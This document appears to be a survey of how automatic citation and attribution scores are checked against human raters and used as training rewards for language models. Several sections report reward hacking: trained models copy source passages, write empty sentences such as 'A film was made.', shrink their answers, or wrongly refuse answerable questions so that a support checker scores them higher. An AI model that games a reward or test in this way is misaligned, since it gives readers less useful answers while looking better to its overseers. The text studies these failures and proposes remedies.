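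In the system that retrieves first, the answers changed along with the passages, as the jump in exact match shows, so the gain of 5.9 points doesn't measure the choice of passage alone. The system that answers first isolates that choice better, because its exact match stayed at 49.5. But its gain of 3.4 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent.

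The AutoAIS column is empty for the reranked versions because Bohnet and colleagues judged them only by human ratings. They encourage other researchers to also distinguish between using an automatic score in a system and using it to evaluate one.

In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) also measured how often a perfect choice of passage would have supported the answer, which neither earlier test did. Their system answered questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, and raters labelled every passage it had used, usually five to ten per question. On average, the retriever's first choice supported the answer 25.8% of the time. The passage with the highest entailment score did so 36.8% of the time, and a perfect choice would have done so 41.3% of the time.

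The classifier achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. It was trained on the same six datasets as the classifier behind AutoAIS and worked on English translations. Results ranged from 39.6% out of a possible 40.9% in Russian to 29.1% out of 37.3% in Japanese. The classifier chose from at most ten candidates, while Bohnet and colleagues used fifty, so it had fewer chances to pick one it had wrongly accepted.

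### Supported answers that the classifier rejects

On XSum, the classifier accepted far more summaries than the raters did. In question answering, the reverse can happen. Raters accepted 48.6% of the low-resource system's answers, while AutoAIS accepted 41.9%.

That system finds its passages with BM25, a formula that ranks them by the words they share with a query. Raters accepted 2 to 7 points more answers than AutoAIS did for all seven systems that used BM25. For the ten that used a neural retriever, the difference ranged from 1 point fewer to 3 points more.

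This bias can distort comparisons between systems despite the high overall correlation. Replacing BM25 with a neural retriever in the low-resource system raised its AutoAIS score by 8.2 points but its human rating by only 3.3. The lexical overlap heuristic is unlikely to be the cause. BM25 retrieves passages by matching words, so a classifier biased towards overlap should have scored BM25 systems too high rather than too low.

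Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger gap of this kind in *EXPERTQA*. They asked 484 experts in 32 fields to write questions from their work and then judge six systems' answers. The experts marked whether the cited source fully supported each sentence. The table compares the classifier's verdicts with theirs. Precision is the share of sentences accepted by the classifier that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of sentences accepted by the experts that the classifier also accepted.

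| How the system found its sources | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Google, then answered | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Searched a web archive, then answered | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Answered, then searched a web archive | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Answered, then searched Google | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, citing from memory | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| All systems | 0.88 | 0.38 |

For every 100 sentences that the experts considered supported, the classifier accepted 38, along with about 5 that the experts rejected. Its acceptances were usually right, but its rejections were weak evidence that a sentence was unsupported. A perfect classifier would have a recall of 1 for every system, so the differences in the recall column are all classifier error. These differences would make a system that answers first look much worse than one that searches first, even if experts found their answers equally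 well supported.

Malaviya and colleagues give two examples of sentences that the classifier wrongly rejected. In the first, an answer recommends baking soda or calcium carbonate for raising the pH of pool water. The source explains that alkalis raise the pH and names baking soda but not calcium carbonate. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the sentence. In the second, an answer lists radiological signs of fetal death and cites two sources. One source covers gas in the fetus and the other covers Deuel's halo sign, so a reader has to combine them.

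In the pool example, the expert filled in a missing fact and the classifier did not, the reverse of the Irish ambassador example from XSum. Whether a classifier looks too lenient or too strict therefore depends partly on the raters' standard.

The way Malaviya and colleagues handled long sources may also have lowered recall. When a source was too long for the classifier, they kept only the two sentences with the highest entailment scores. A sentence that summarises a whole page therefore could not pass, however well the page supported it.

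After Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on some of the experts' labels, its recall on other examples rose from 0.38 to 0.91, while its precision fell only from 0.88 to 0.82. The original low recall was therefore not due to the model's size or design.

### Scoring answers with citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for longer answers, which usually need several citations. It has three sets of questions: ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need several short answers; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, which contains mostly how and why questions from Reddit.

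ALCE uses the mixture classifier for two citation scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are entailed by their cited passages together. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is not useful if the sentence's cited passages together don't entail it, or if the citation's own passage doesn't entail the sentence but the other cited passages do.

To check the scores, Gao and colleagues had people judge answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model. They also tested reranking by sampling four ChatGPT answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. The table gives citation recall in per cent.

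| Questions | Answers | Raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| ASQA | ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 |
| ELI5 | Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT, best of four | 59.7 | 63.0 |

Without reranking, the classifier's scores and the raters' differed by at most 2 points. With reranking, which chose among four answers, the classifier's scores were too high by 4.6 points on ASQA and 3.3 on ELI5. Reranking improved the classifier's score on ASQA by 8.6 points, but the raters found an improvement of 4.6. On ELI5, the classifier's score rose by 10.2 points and the raters' by 8.9. Even this mild selection inflated the classifier's score, though it also produced real gains.

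On single sentences, the classifier agreed with raters 85.1% of the time about citation recall. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.698. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so the classifier achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over chance. For citation precision, it agreed with raters 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525.

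Citation precision is known to be flawed because the classifier cannot detect partial support. It may mark a passage as irrelevant when the passage supports only part of a sentence. Raters disagreed with the classifier on about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant.

These checks support using ALCE to compare systems like the ones Gao and colleagues tested. But the checks used only 100 sampled examples, and none of the generators had been trained on the classifier's scores. The checks therefore don't establish that the same agreement would hold after such training, and the reranking results suggest that it would fall.

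### Training on the benchmark's own scores

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into rewards. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, and first taught it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then trained it on three rewards:

| Reward | What earns +0.2 | What costs 0.2 | Where the model receives it |
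|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Each expected answer the response contains | Each one it lacks | End of the response |
| Citation recall | Each sentence its cited passages entail | Each sentence they don't entail | End of the sentence |
| Citation precision | Each useful citation | Each other citation | Closing bracket of the citation |

The two training methods were rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several possible continuations after each sentence, and the program kept those with the highest total reward. The model then learned to imitate the best complete response. In reinforcement learning, the model was trained directly on the rewards, with a KL penalty.

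Huang and colleagues used the mixture classifier to calculate both the citation rewards for rejection sampling and the citation scores they reported. For reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a smaller entailment model to save computing time. The table gives results on new questions, in per cent.

| Model | ASQA correct | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 correct | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
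|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA after imitation | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| With rejection sampling | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| With both | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

On QAMPARI, the two citation scores rose by only about 1 point.

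The correctness gain on ASQA is the easiest to trust, because a program checks whether the response contains the expected answers word for word. The gains in citation scores are harder to interpret, because responses chosen by the mixture classifier should do especially well when the same classifier scores them. Rejection sampling raised citation recall on ELI5 by 9.1 points, while reinforcement learning with the smaller model raised it by 1.6. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using the same classifier to choose and score responses.

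Reinforcement learning after rejection sampling added another 2.1 points of citation recall and 5.2 points of citation precision on ELI5. These gains are better evidence than the earlier ones because a different model supplied the reward, but they still show only that two automatic judges agree.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards. Removing the two citation rewards cut citation recall on ASQA from 77.7% to 49.5%, while correctness rose slightly and the responses grew longer. Removing the correctness reward raised citation recall to 79.4% and lowered correctness by half a point. The correctness reward therefore limits how far the model can raise its score from the classifier, but the effect is small in these figures.

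### When leaving a sentence out pays

The size of the rewards determines which sentences are worth writing. Suppose a sentence has one citation and the classifier accepts it with probability $p$. Acceptance earns 0.2 for the sentence and 0.2 for the citation, and rejection costs the same amounts. The expected reward is

$$0.4p - 0.4(1-p) = 0.4(2p - 1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. On ExpertQA, the classifier accepted only 38% of the claims that the experts considered fully supported. At that rate, even a supported sentence would lose about 0.1 on average, so the model would do better to leave it out. Expected answers are an exception, because including one is worth 0.4 more than omitting it. The model also gains from adding any sentence that the classifier readily accepts, whether or not a reader needs it.

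Training on entailment scores would most discourage sentences that combine sources or depend on a reader's background knowledge, because the classifier has low recall on them, whatever the cause.

Huang and colleagues tested their model on the ExpertQA questions, which it had not seen in training. AutoAIS rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1%, while the number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. Multiplying the two gives about 3,740 sentences accepted by the classifier before and 4,140 after, so the model did more than delete rejected text. But the classifier could have started accepting some sentences that were already supported because the model worded them more like the source, and experts would see no improvement in support from that change.

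ELI5 would be a good place to look for an inherited artefact, because answers to why questions need reasons, and in SNLI and MNLI a stated reason is a sign that a hypothesis is neutral. If the mixture classifier gives supported reasons scores that are too low, training on those scores would teach the model to explain less. Correctness on ELI5 did fall slightly, from 12.0% to 11.5%, while citation scores rose.

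A simpler explanation for that fall in correctness is that the model learned to stay with its sources, which would lower correctness even if the classifier were perfect. The retrieved passages contained only about 9% of the expected claims on ELI5, so a model could exceed that figure only by using outside knowledge.

### Thirty responses read by hand

Huang and colleagues read 30 responses from the final model and sorted the citation errors they found. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors. The model had misread a passage or combined passages wrongly in 12, cited irrelevant passages in 6, and cited the wrong passage number in 1. They report no study in which raters compared the model before and after training.

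In one response, the model wrote that 34 football players from Purdue University had received all-star recognition and that "four of these players" were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The sources support both numbers but don't establish that the four were among the 34. A classifier that scores each sentence separately is unlikely to detect this, because its input doesn't show who "these players" are.

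This reading shows that errors remained after training, but not whether training made them rarer or more common, because there is no matching count for the earlier model. Huang and colleagues also don't report which errors the classifier had accepted. They noticed that responses had become more extractive, meaning closer to the wording of the passages.

A separate measure of factual accuracy, FActScore, hardly moved on the ExpertQA questions: it was 83.5% after imitation and 83.8% at the end. It splits an answer into small claims and checks them against evidence. Since it measures whether claims are true rather than whether the cited passages support them, it neither confirms nor contradicts the rise in AutoAIS.

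Raters could settle the question with the method that Gao and colleagues used for reranking. They would judge the model's answers to the same questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. If citation recall rose by about as much when measured by the raters as when measured by the classifier, using the same classifier for the reward and the metric would have done little harm.

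### Agreement between newer judges and people

Developers increasingly use large language models instead of entailment classifiers as judges. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward in which a language model scores each claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the model also assesses whether it needs one. Partial credit avoids ALCE's all-or-nothing verdicts, but the reward still depends on one model's judgement.

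Automatic measures of citation quality still agree imperfectly with human judgements. *CiteEval* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.731 between a GPT-4o-based measure and human ratings of single statements, and 0.668 for whole responses. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the researchers labelled 200 statements themselves, without seeing the verdicts of their judge, Qwen3-80B. The judge matched their citation scores 81.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.706. This kappa is close to the 0.698 in ALCE, though the tasks and labels were different.

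A single agreement figure can also mislead, because agreement depends heavily on the dataset. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic measures with human labels on several sets of answers. The table gives ROC AUC in per cent for three of them: a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI; BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are; and MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against sources.

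| Dataset | MNLI classifier | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short answers) | 90.4 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 53.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82.2 | 83.8 | 78.3 |
| ExpertQA | 56.5 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short quotations) | 80.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

The MNLI classifier was the best of the eight measures on AttributedQA but little better than guessing on LFQA. Answer length can't fully explain the difference, because the classifier did well on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Evidence length may contribute, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, but the classifier still scored 93.4 on AttributedQA and 59.7 on ExpertQA when Ding and colleagues compared evidence of similar length. Another classifier, trained on FEVER, scored 72.0 on LFQA, so entailment models do not all do equally badly on that dataset.

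Choosing a measure by its performance on other datasets did not work either. Ding and colleagues took the measure with the best average on three datasets and applied it to a fourth. On average, it scored 17 points below the best measure for that dataset. They recommend checking any measure against human labels from the dataset where it will be used.

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the worst failures, scoring between 73 and 92 on the four datasets other than HAGRID. It cost about 100 times as much as the automatic measures and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

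Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but less with the human labels (kappa about 0.47). On Stanford-GenSearch, their agreement with each other reached 0.90, even though they diverged from the human labels.

A vote among several judges is therefore not a reliable substitute for human labels. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes the same argument about judges that disagree, since a majority vote only combines their different thresholds for support. Agreement between judges creates a further risk in training, because a generator trained on one model's verdicts could also score better with another model while human raters saw no change.

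## Copying in answers trained on a support score

Huang and colleagues noticed that answers became more extractive when they trained a model on citation rewards. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in four open models in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained the models on the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. A support checker is a model that scores single sentences against source passages. One of the four, Qwen3.5-9B, ended up giving answers of about 14 words, most of them copied.

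### The task, the checker and GRPO

Each model received a question with a few retrieved passages and wrote an answer of several sentences. The 3,689 training questions came from ASQA and from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. The prompt required the models to answer only from the passages and "in your own words", so copying violated the instructions.

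Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words are copied. Otherwise it is authored, meaning written by the model. An authored sentence is vacuous if the checker would accept it with only the question as its source. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song.

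The checker was Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a language model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 35,000 examples. Of these, 21,000 (60%) come from ANLI, so this recent checker was still trained mostly on NLI data. The other 14,000 are synthetic and follow a recipe from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). In one half of that recipe, a language model writes a document in which each fact in a claim can be inferred only by combining two sentences, then writes a second version without one of the two. This is meant to teach the checker to verify every part of a claim. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences to which the checker assigns at least a 50% probability of being supported.

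The model was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It wrote a group of eight answers to each question. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update made every word of an answer more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the value network that Roit and colleagues had to train.

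An example from Pham and colleagues shows the drawback of judging whole answers. Suppose a group has only two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and gets 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. Rewards of 1 and 0.99 would have produced almost the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. A small but consistent preference in the reward can therefore have a large effect.

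On answers sampled before training, GRPO's advantages favoured copied sentences almost as often as good ones. Among sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of the authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

### Why copying raises the reward

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. The reward is the number of accepted sentences divided by the total:

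$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

If $\rho = n_c/n$ is the share of sentences that are copied, then $n_a/n = 1-\rho$, and

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

The reward therefore rises with the share of copied sentences whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. The checker did so for all four models on all four datasets that Pham and colleagues sampled. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, it rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones, so $s_a$ is 0.847 and $s_c$ is 0.958. Without any change in the reliability of the model's own sentences, the average reward would rise from 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences to 0.903 with half copied and 0.958 with all copied.

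The preference for copying would affect reranking too. Before any training, choosing the highest-reward answer of the eight raised the copy share (the percentage of words copied) for every model and dataset.

Under the formula, a model can raise its expected reward by shortening an answer if it can tell which sentences are most likely to be supported and drop the others. The formula alone does not favour shorter answers, because if every sentence had the same chance of being supported, a one-sentence answer and a five-sentence answer would have the same expected reward.

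### What the models learned to write

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Exact match is the percentage of expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. The vacuous column gives the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. A refusal is an answer in which every sentence declines to answer.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
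|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| Preference pairs, equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

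With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum, while the answers lost over a third of their correct content. After training, 81.0% of answers contained no authored sentence, compared with 15.4% before. Copying explains at most 8.7 points of the 11.8-point rise in reward, because an answer with only copied sentences would earn 95.8 at the original support rates. The rest must have come from sentences that were easier to support, which is consistent with the answers getting shorter.

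Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copied less when trained on the same reward. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank from 24 words to fewer than 8. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5. A reward that favours copying does not always produce it, because a model may first learn to write less informative sentences that also score well.

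The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more of its sentences were vacuous. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, which were not used in training, the two Qwen models trained with this penalty refused 44% to 76% of the questions. The two Llama models copied more instead. The penalty's weight was 0.04. At that weight, the ideal policy would in theory favour an answer with a reward of 1 over an equally likely one with a reward of 0.9 by $e^{0.1/0.04}$, or about 12 to 1. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would reduce the shortcuts only by also reducing the gain in reward. Even if they are right, some strength might keep part of the gain while doing little harm.

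The copy penalty subtracted the copy share, weighted by the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$, from the reward, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but Qwen3.5-9B then refused 64.5% of the questions. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, since the average reward could not otherwise have reached 92.0. A statement that the passages lack the answer may be hard for the checker to reject, and it can be made without copying words from them.

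Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were wrong because the passages answered the question at least in part, according to a language model that served as judge. One question was about the tax rate for lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, California does not tax winnings from its own lottery, but with either the copy penalty or the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

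The last two rows of the table come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward. Copying rose to 53.4%, and it still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair had nearly equal copy shares and numbers of sentences. Those matched pairs had almost no difference in copying between the good and bad examples, so the model seems to have moved closer to the passages because that is a general way to write better-supported text.

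### Real support and checker error

Copied sentences could score higher because they are better supported, or because the checker overrates text that resembles its source. The second explanation is plausible because classifiers trained on NLI data tend to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, but human labels show that the first is at least partly right. In 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth's labelled answers, annotators marked errors in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the authored ones. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the lowest copy share and 0.6% in the tenth with the highest.

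In the human labels, support is 10.3 points higher for copied sentences than for authored ones, so a perfect checker would also have rewarded copying. The checker's gaps on the four models' RAGTruth answers were 3.8 to 10.1 points, so real differences in support could explain the whole incentive to copy on that dataset. This comparison is rough because the labelled answers came from other models.

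Another comparison attributes more of the gap between copied and authored sentences to checker error. On ASQA, the checker's gap for Qwen3.5-9B was 11.1 points. Pham and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judge the authored sentences, and it found only 5.1% of them unsupported. Even if every copied sentence was supported, the real gap would then be 5.1 points, or 46% of the incentive to copy, and checker error would account for at least the other 54%. But the judge may be too lenient, since a sentence counted as unsupported only when the judge was almost certain.

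For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, human annotators found 33.2% of the authored sentences unsupported, while the checker rejected 24.3%, so if anything it rejected too few. The checker's rejection rate was 18.3 points higher for authored sentences than for copied ones. The gap in human judgements would be smaller only if people rejected more than about 15% of the copied sentences, far above the 1.9% in RAGTruth.

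These figures suggest that checker error explains between none and somewhat over half of the incentive to copy, depending on the model and the dataset. The overlap heuristic can explain at most that share, because a checker can wrongly reject an authored sentence for other reasons, such as the sentence combining facts from several passages. The copying itself can't be divided in the same proportions. GRPO rescales the rewards, so halving the incentive would not halve the copying, and real support alone would probably have produced it.

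Other evidence shows that support scores rise as text gets closer to its source. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences into thirds by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar. A second checker, not used in training, showed the same trend. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) compared ways of summarising retrieved documents and found that summaries made of extracted sentences had the highest MiniCheck scores, while summaries in new words were closest to the reference answers. None of these comparisons includes human labels, so the closer text may have scored higher because it was more accurate.

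Ramprasad and Wallace tested more directly whether such measures depend on surface cues. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from shallow features such as word overlap, then separated the summaries it confidently got right from those it confidently got wrong. All six measures they tested, including MiniCheck, did worse on the second group. A measure that ignored surface cues should have lost less accuracy, though some summaries in that group may also be hard for other reasons.

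Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, draw the opposite conclusion from RAGTruth and train models to copy more. They compared the six models that wrote its answers to questions and found that the ones that copied more wrote fewer unsupported words. They then prompted models to write answers with a lot of copied text and used DPO to train other models towards such answers. With 365 training questions, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of FaithEval's questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. FaithEval's passages contain false statements, and the correct answer is the one the passage supports, so this is good evidence that the model learned to rely on its source over its memory.

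A high support score is weaker evidence that copied prose serves readers well. When Llama-3.1-8B answered RAGTruth questions only by selecting and reordering source sentences, its average AlignScore was 94.8, compared with 72.8 for ordinary answers with citations. But the text was less predictable to a language model, which Long and colleagues use as a sign of poorer fluency. Pham and colleagues also cite a study of search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward suits applications that need verbatim quotations.

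### Credit for sentences the model wrote itself

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose is called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Any other sentence earns a credit that grows with the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and full at 1. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of eight answers, so a sentence's advantage no longer depends on the rest of its answer.

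In the earlier example with two answers, suppose the checker is certain about every sentence. The four supported sentences in the model's own words get a credit of 1, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one get 0. The average credit is 2/3, so the advantage is +0.71 for each of the four sentences with a credit of 1 and −1.41 for each of the other two. A refusal that the checker would accept when given only the question also gets 0.

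The table compares results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five datasets. Gemma-4-31B judged which authored sentences were unsupported, and a smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported ones. The "sentence reward" compares sentences in the same way but gives full credit to every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Words | Refusals (%) |
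|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| Copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate only because the model rarely answers, so the first column is of little use without the second. Scoring sentences separately, as the sentence reward does, is not enough to prevent copying. On every dataset, all four models copied more after training with this reward than before.

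Authored-Sentence Credit reduced the error rate of authored sentences in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals fell in every combination. The checker was the same as before, so much of the problem lay in what the reward gave credit for, and the checker's errors did not make copying unavoidable.

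Training Qwen3.5-9B with one part of the method removed at a time shows what each part does. Without the copy test, the copy share rose to 33.3%. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When each answer again had a single advantage value, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ELI5 questions. For each of 250 questions, they judged one authored sentence from the original model's answer and one from the trained model's, without knowing which model had written it. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's. Their preferences between whole answers were less conclusive. In 75 pairs, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the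 original model's 12 times, and the rest were tied. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Two language-model judges rated the two models about equal.

The copy test detects only matching strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A model could learn to change just enough words to pass, but Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies after training in 17 of the 20 combinations. The trained models also refuse too rarely. On 181 questions that the original models had rightly declined, the judge preferred the trained model's answer only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half. The credit also doesn't depend on relevance. In the lottery example, the trained model's answer was correct but ended with a sentence about how jackpots are paid out over 30 years, which was not part of the question. The largest model had 9 billion parameters,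 and each alternative method had only one training run per model, so larger models or repeated runs might give different results.

### Rewards that use language-model judges

Factuality rewards can also make a model's answers less relevant to the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer open-ended questions without source passages. A language model split each answer into claims and checked them against search results. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims were supported, the basic reward was $F/(T+1)$.

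They also tried two additions, a bonus for the number of supported claims and a bonus for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
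|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, unlike training on the share of supported sentences. This may be partly because the extra 1 in the denominator gives an answer with one supported claim a reward of 0.5 and an answer with ten supported claims a reward of 0.91. But the answers included more facts that had little to do with the question, and the bonus for detail made this worse. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

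Adding the preference bonus to the precision reward raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. This is some evidence that a second judge can restore a quality that a factuality reward leaves out. Training and evaluation used different models as judges, so the improvement is less likely to have depended on one judge's quirks, but Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to confirm the improvement.

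*DR Tulu* describes a way to add such criteria during training. A language model reads several answers to the same question and writes new scoring rules, including negative ones for undesirable habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The system keeps the new rules on which the sampled answers differ most and drops any on which they all score the same. It would therefore drop a rule against copying for any question where every answer copied to the same degree.

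## Changing what the classifier is trained on

If annotation artefacts pass from a dataset through a classifier into generated text, training the classifier on cleaner data should change the text. Researchers have cleaned NLI data, but they have nearly always tested only the classifier, measuring its accuracy on hard test sets or other datasets. Their results still matter for generators, because several of their cleaning methods replace one artefact with another or make the classifier less accurate.

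### Deleting give-away examples

The simplest method is to delete training pairs whose label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create a new artefact, giving the word "no" as an example. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailments. If a developer deletes the 800 contradictions, half of the remaining 200 are entailments and none are contradictions. A classifier could then learn that "no" rules out contradiction, and a generator trained on its scores might add negations. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artefacts across the labels instead, which here would mean keeping 100 of the 800 contradictions.

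Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking mostly for phrases, such as "There are no", so that other uses of "no" could stay in the data. They deleted every training pair whose hypothesis contained a pattern that appeared with one label more often than a set threshold. They then balanced the labels and, for comparison, trained the same classifiers on random samples of equal size. The table gives ESIM's accuracy on SNLI in per cent. Every give-away pattern in the hard pairs points to a wrong label.

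| Training data | Share of SNLI used | All test pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Patterns above 80% deleted | 67% | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| Random sample | 67% | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Patterns above 50% deleted | 4% | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Random sample | 4% | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

Mild deletion raised accuracy on hard pairs by 3 points over the random sample, or about 10 of some 330 pairs, but lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Strict deletion left too little data to train a good classifier. A random 4% of SNLI was still enough for ESIM to learn the patterns, since it got 94.6% of the easy pairs right and fewer than half of the hard ones.

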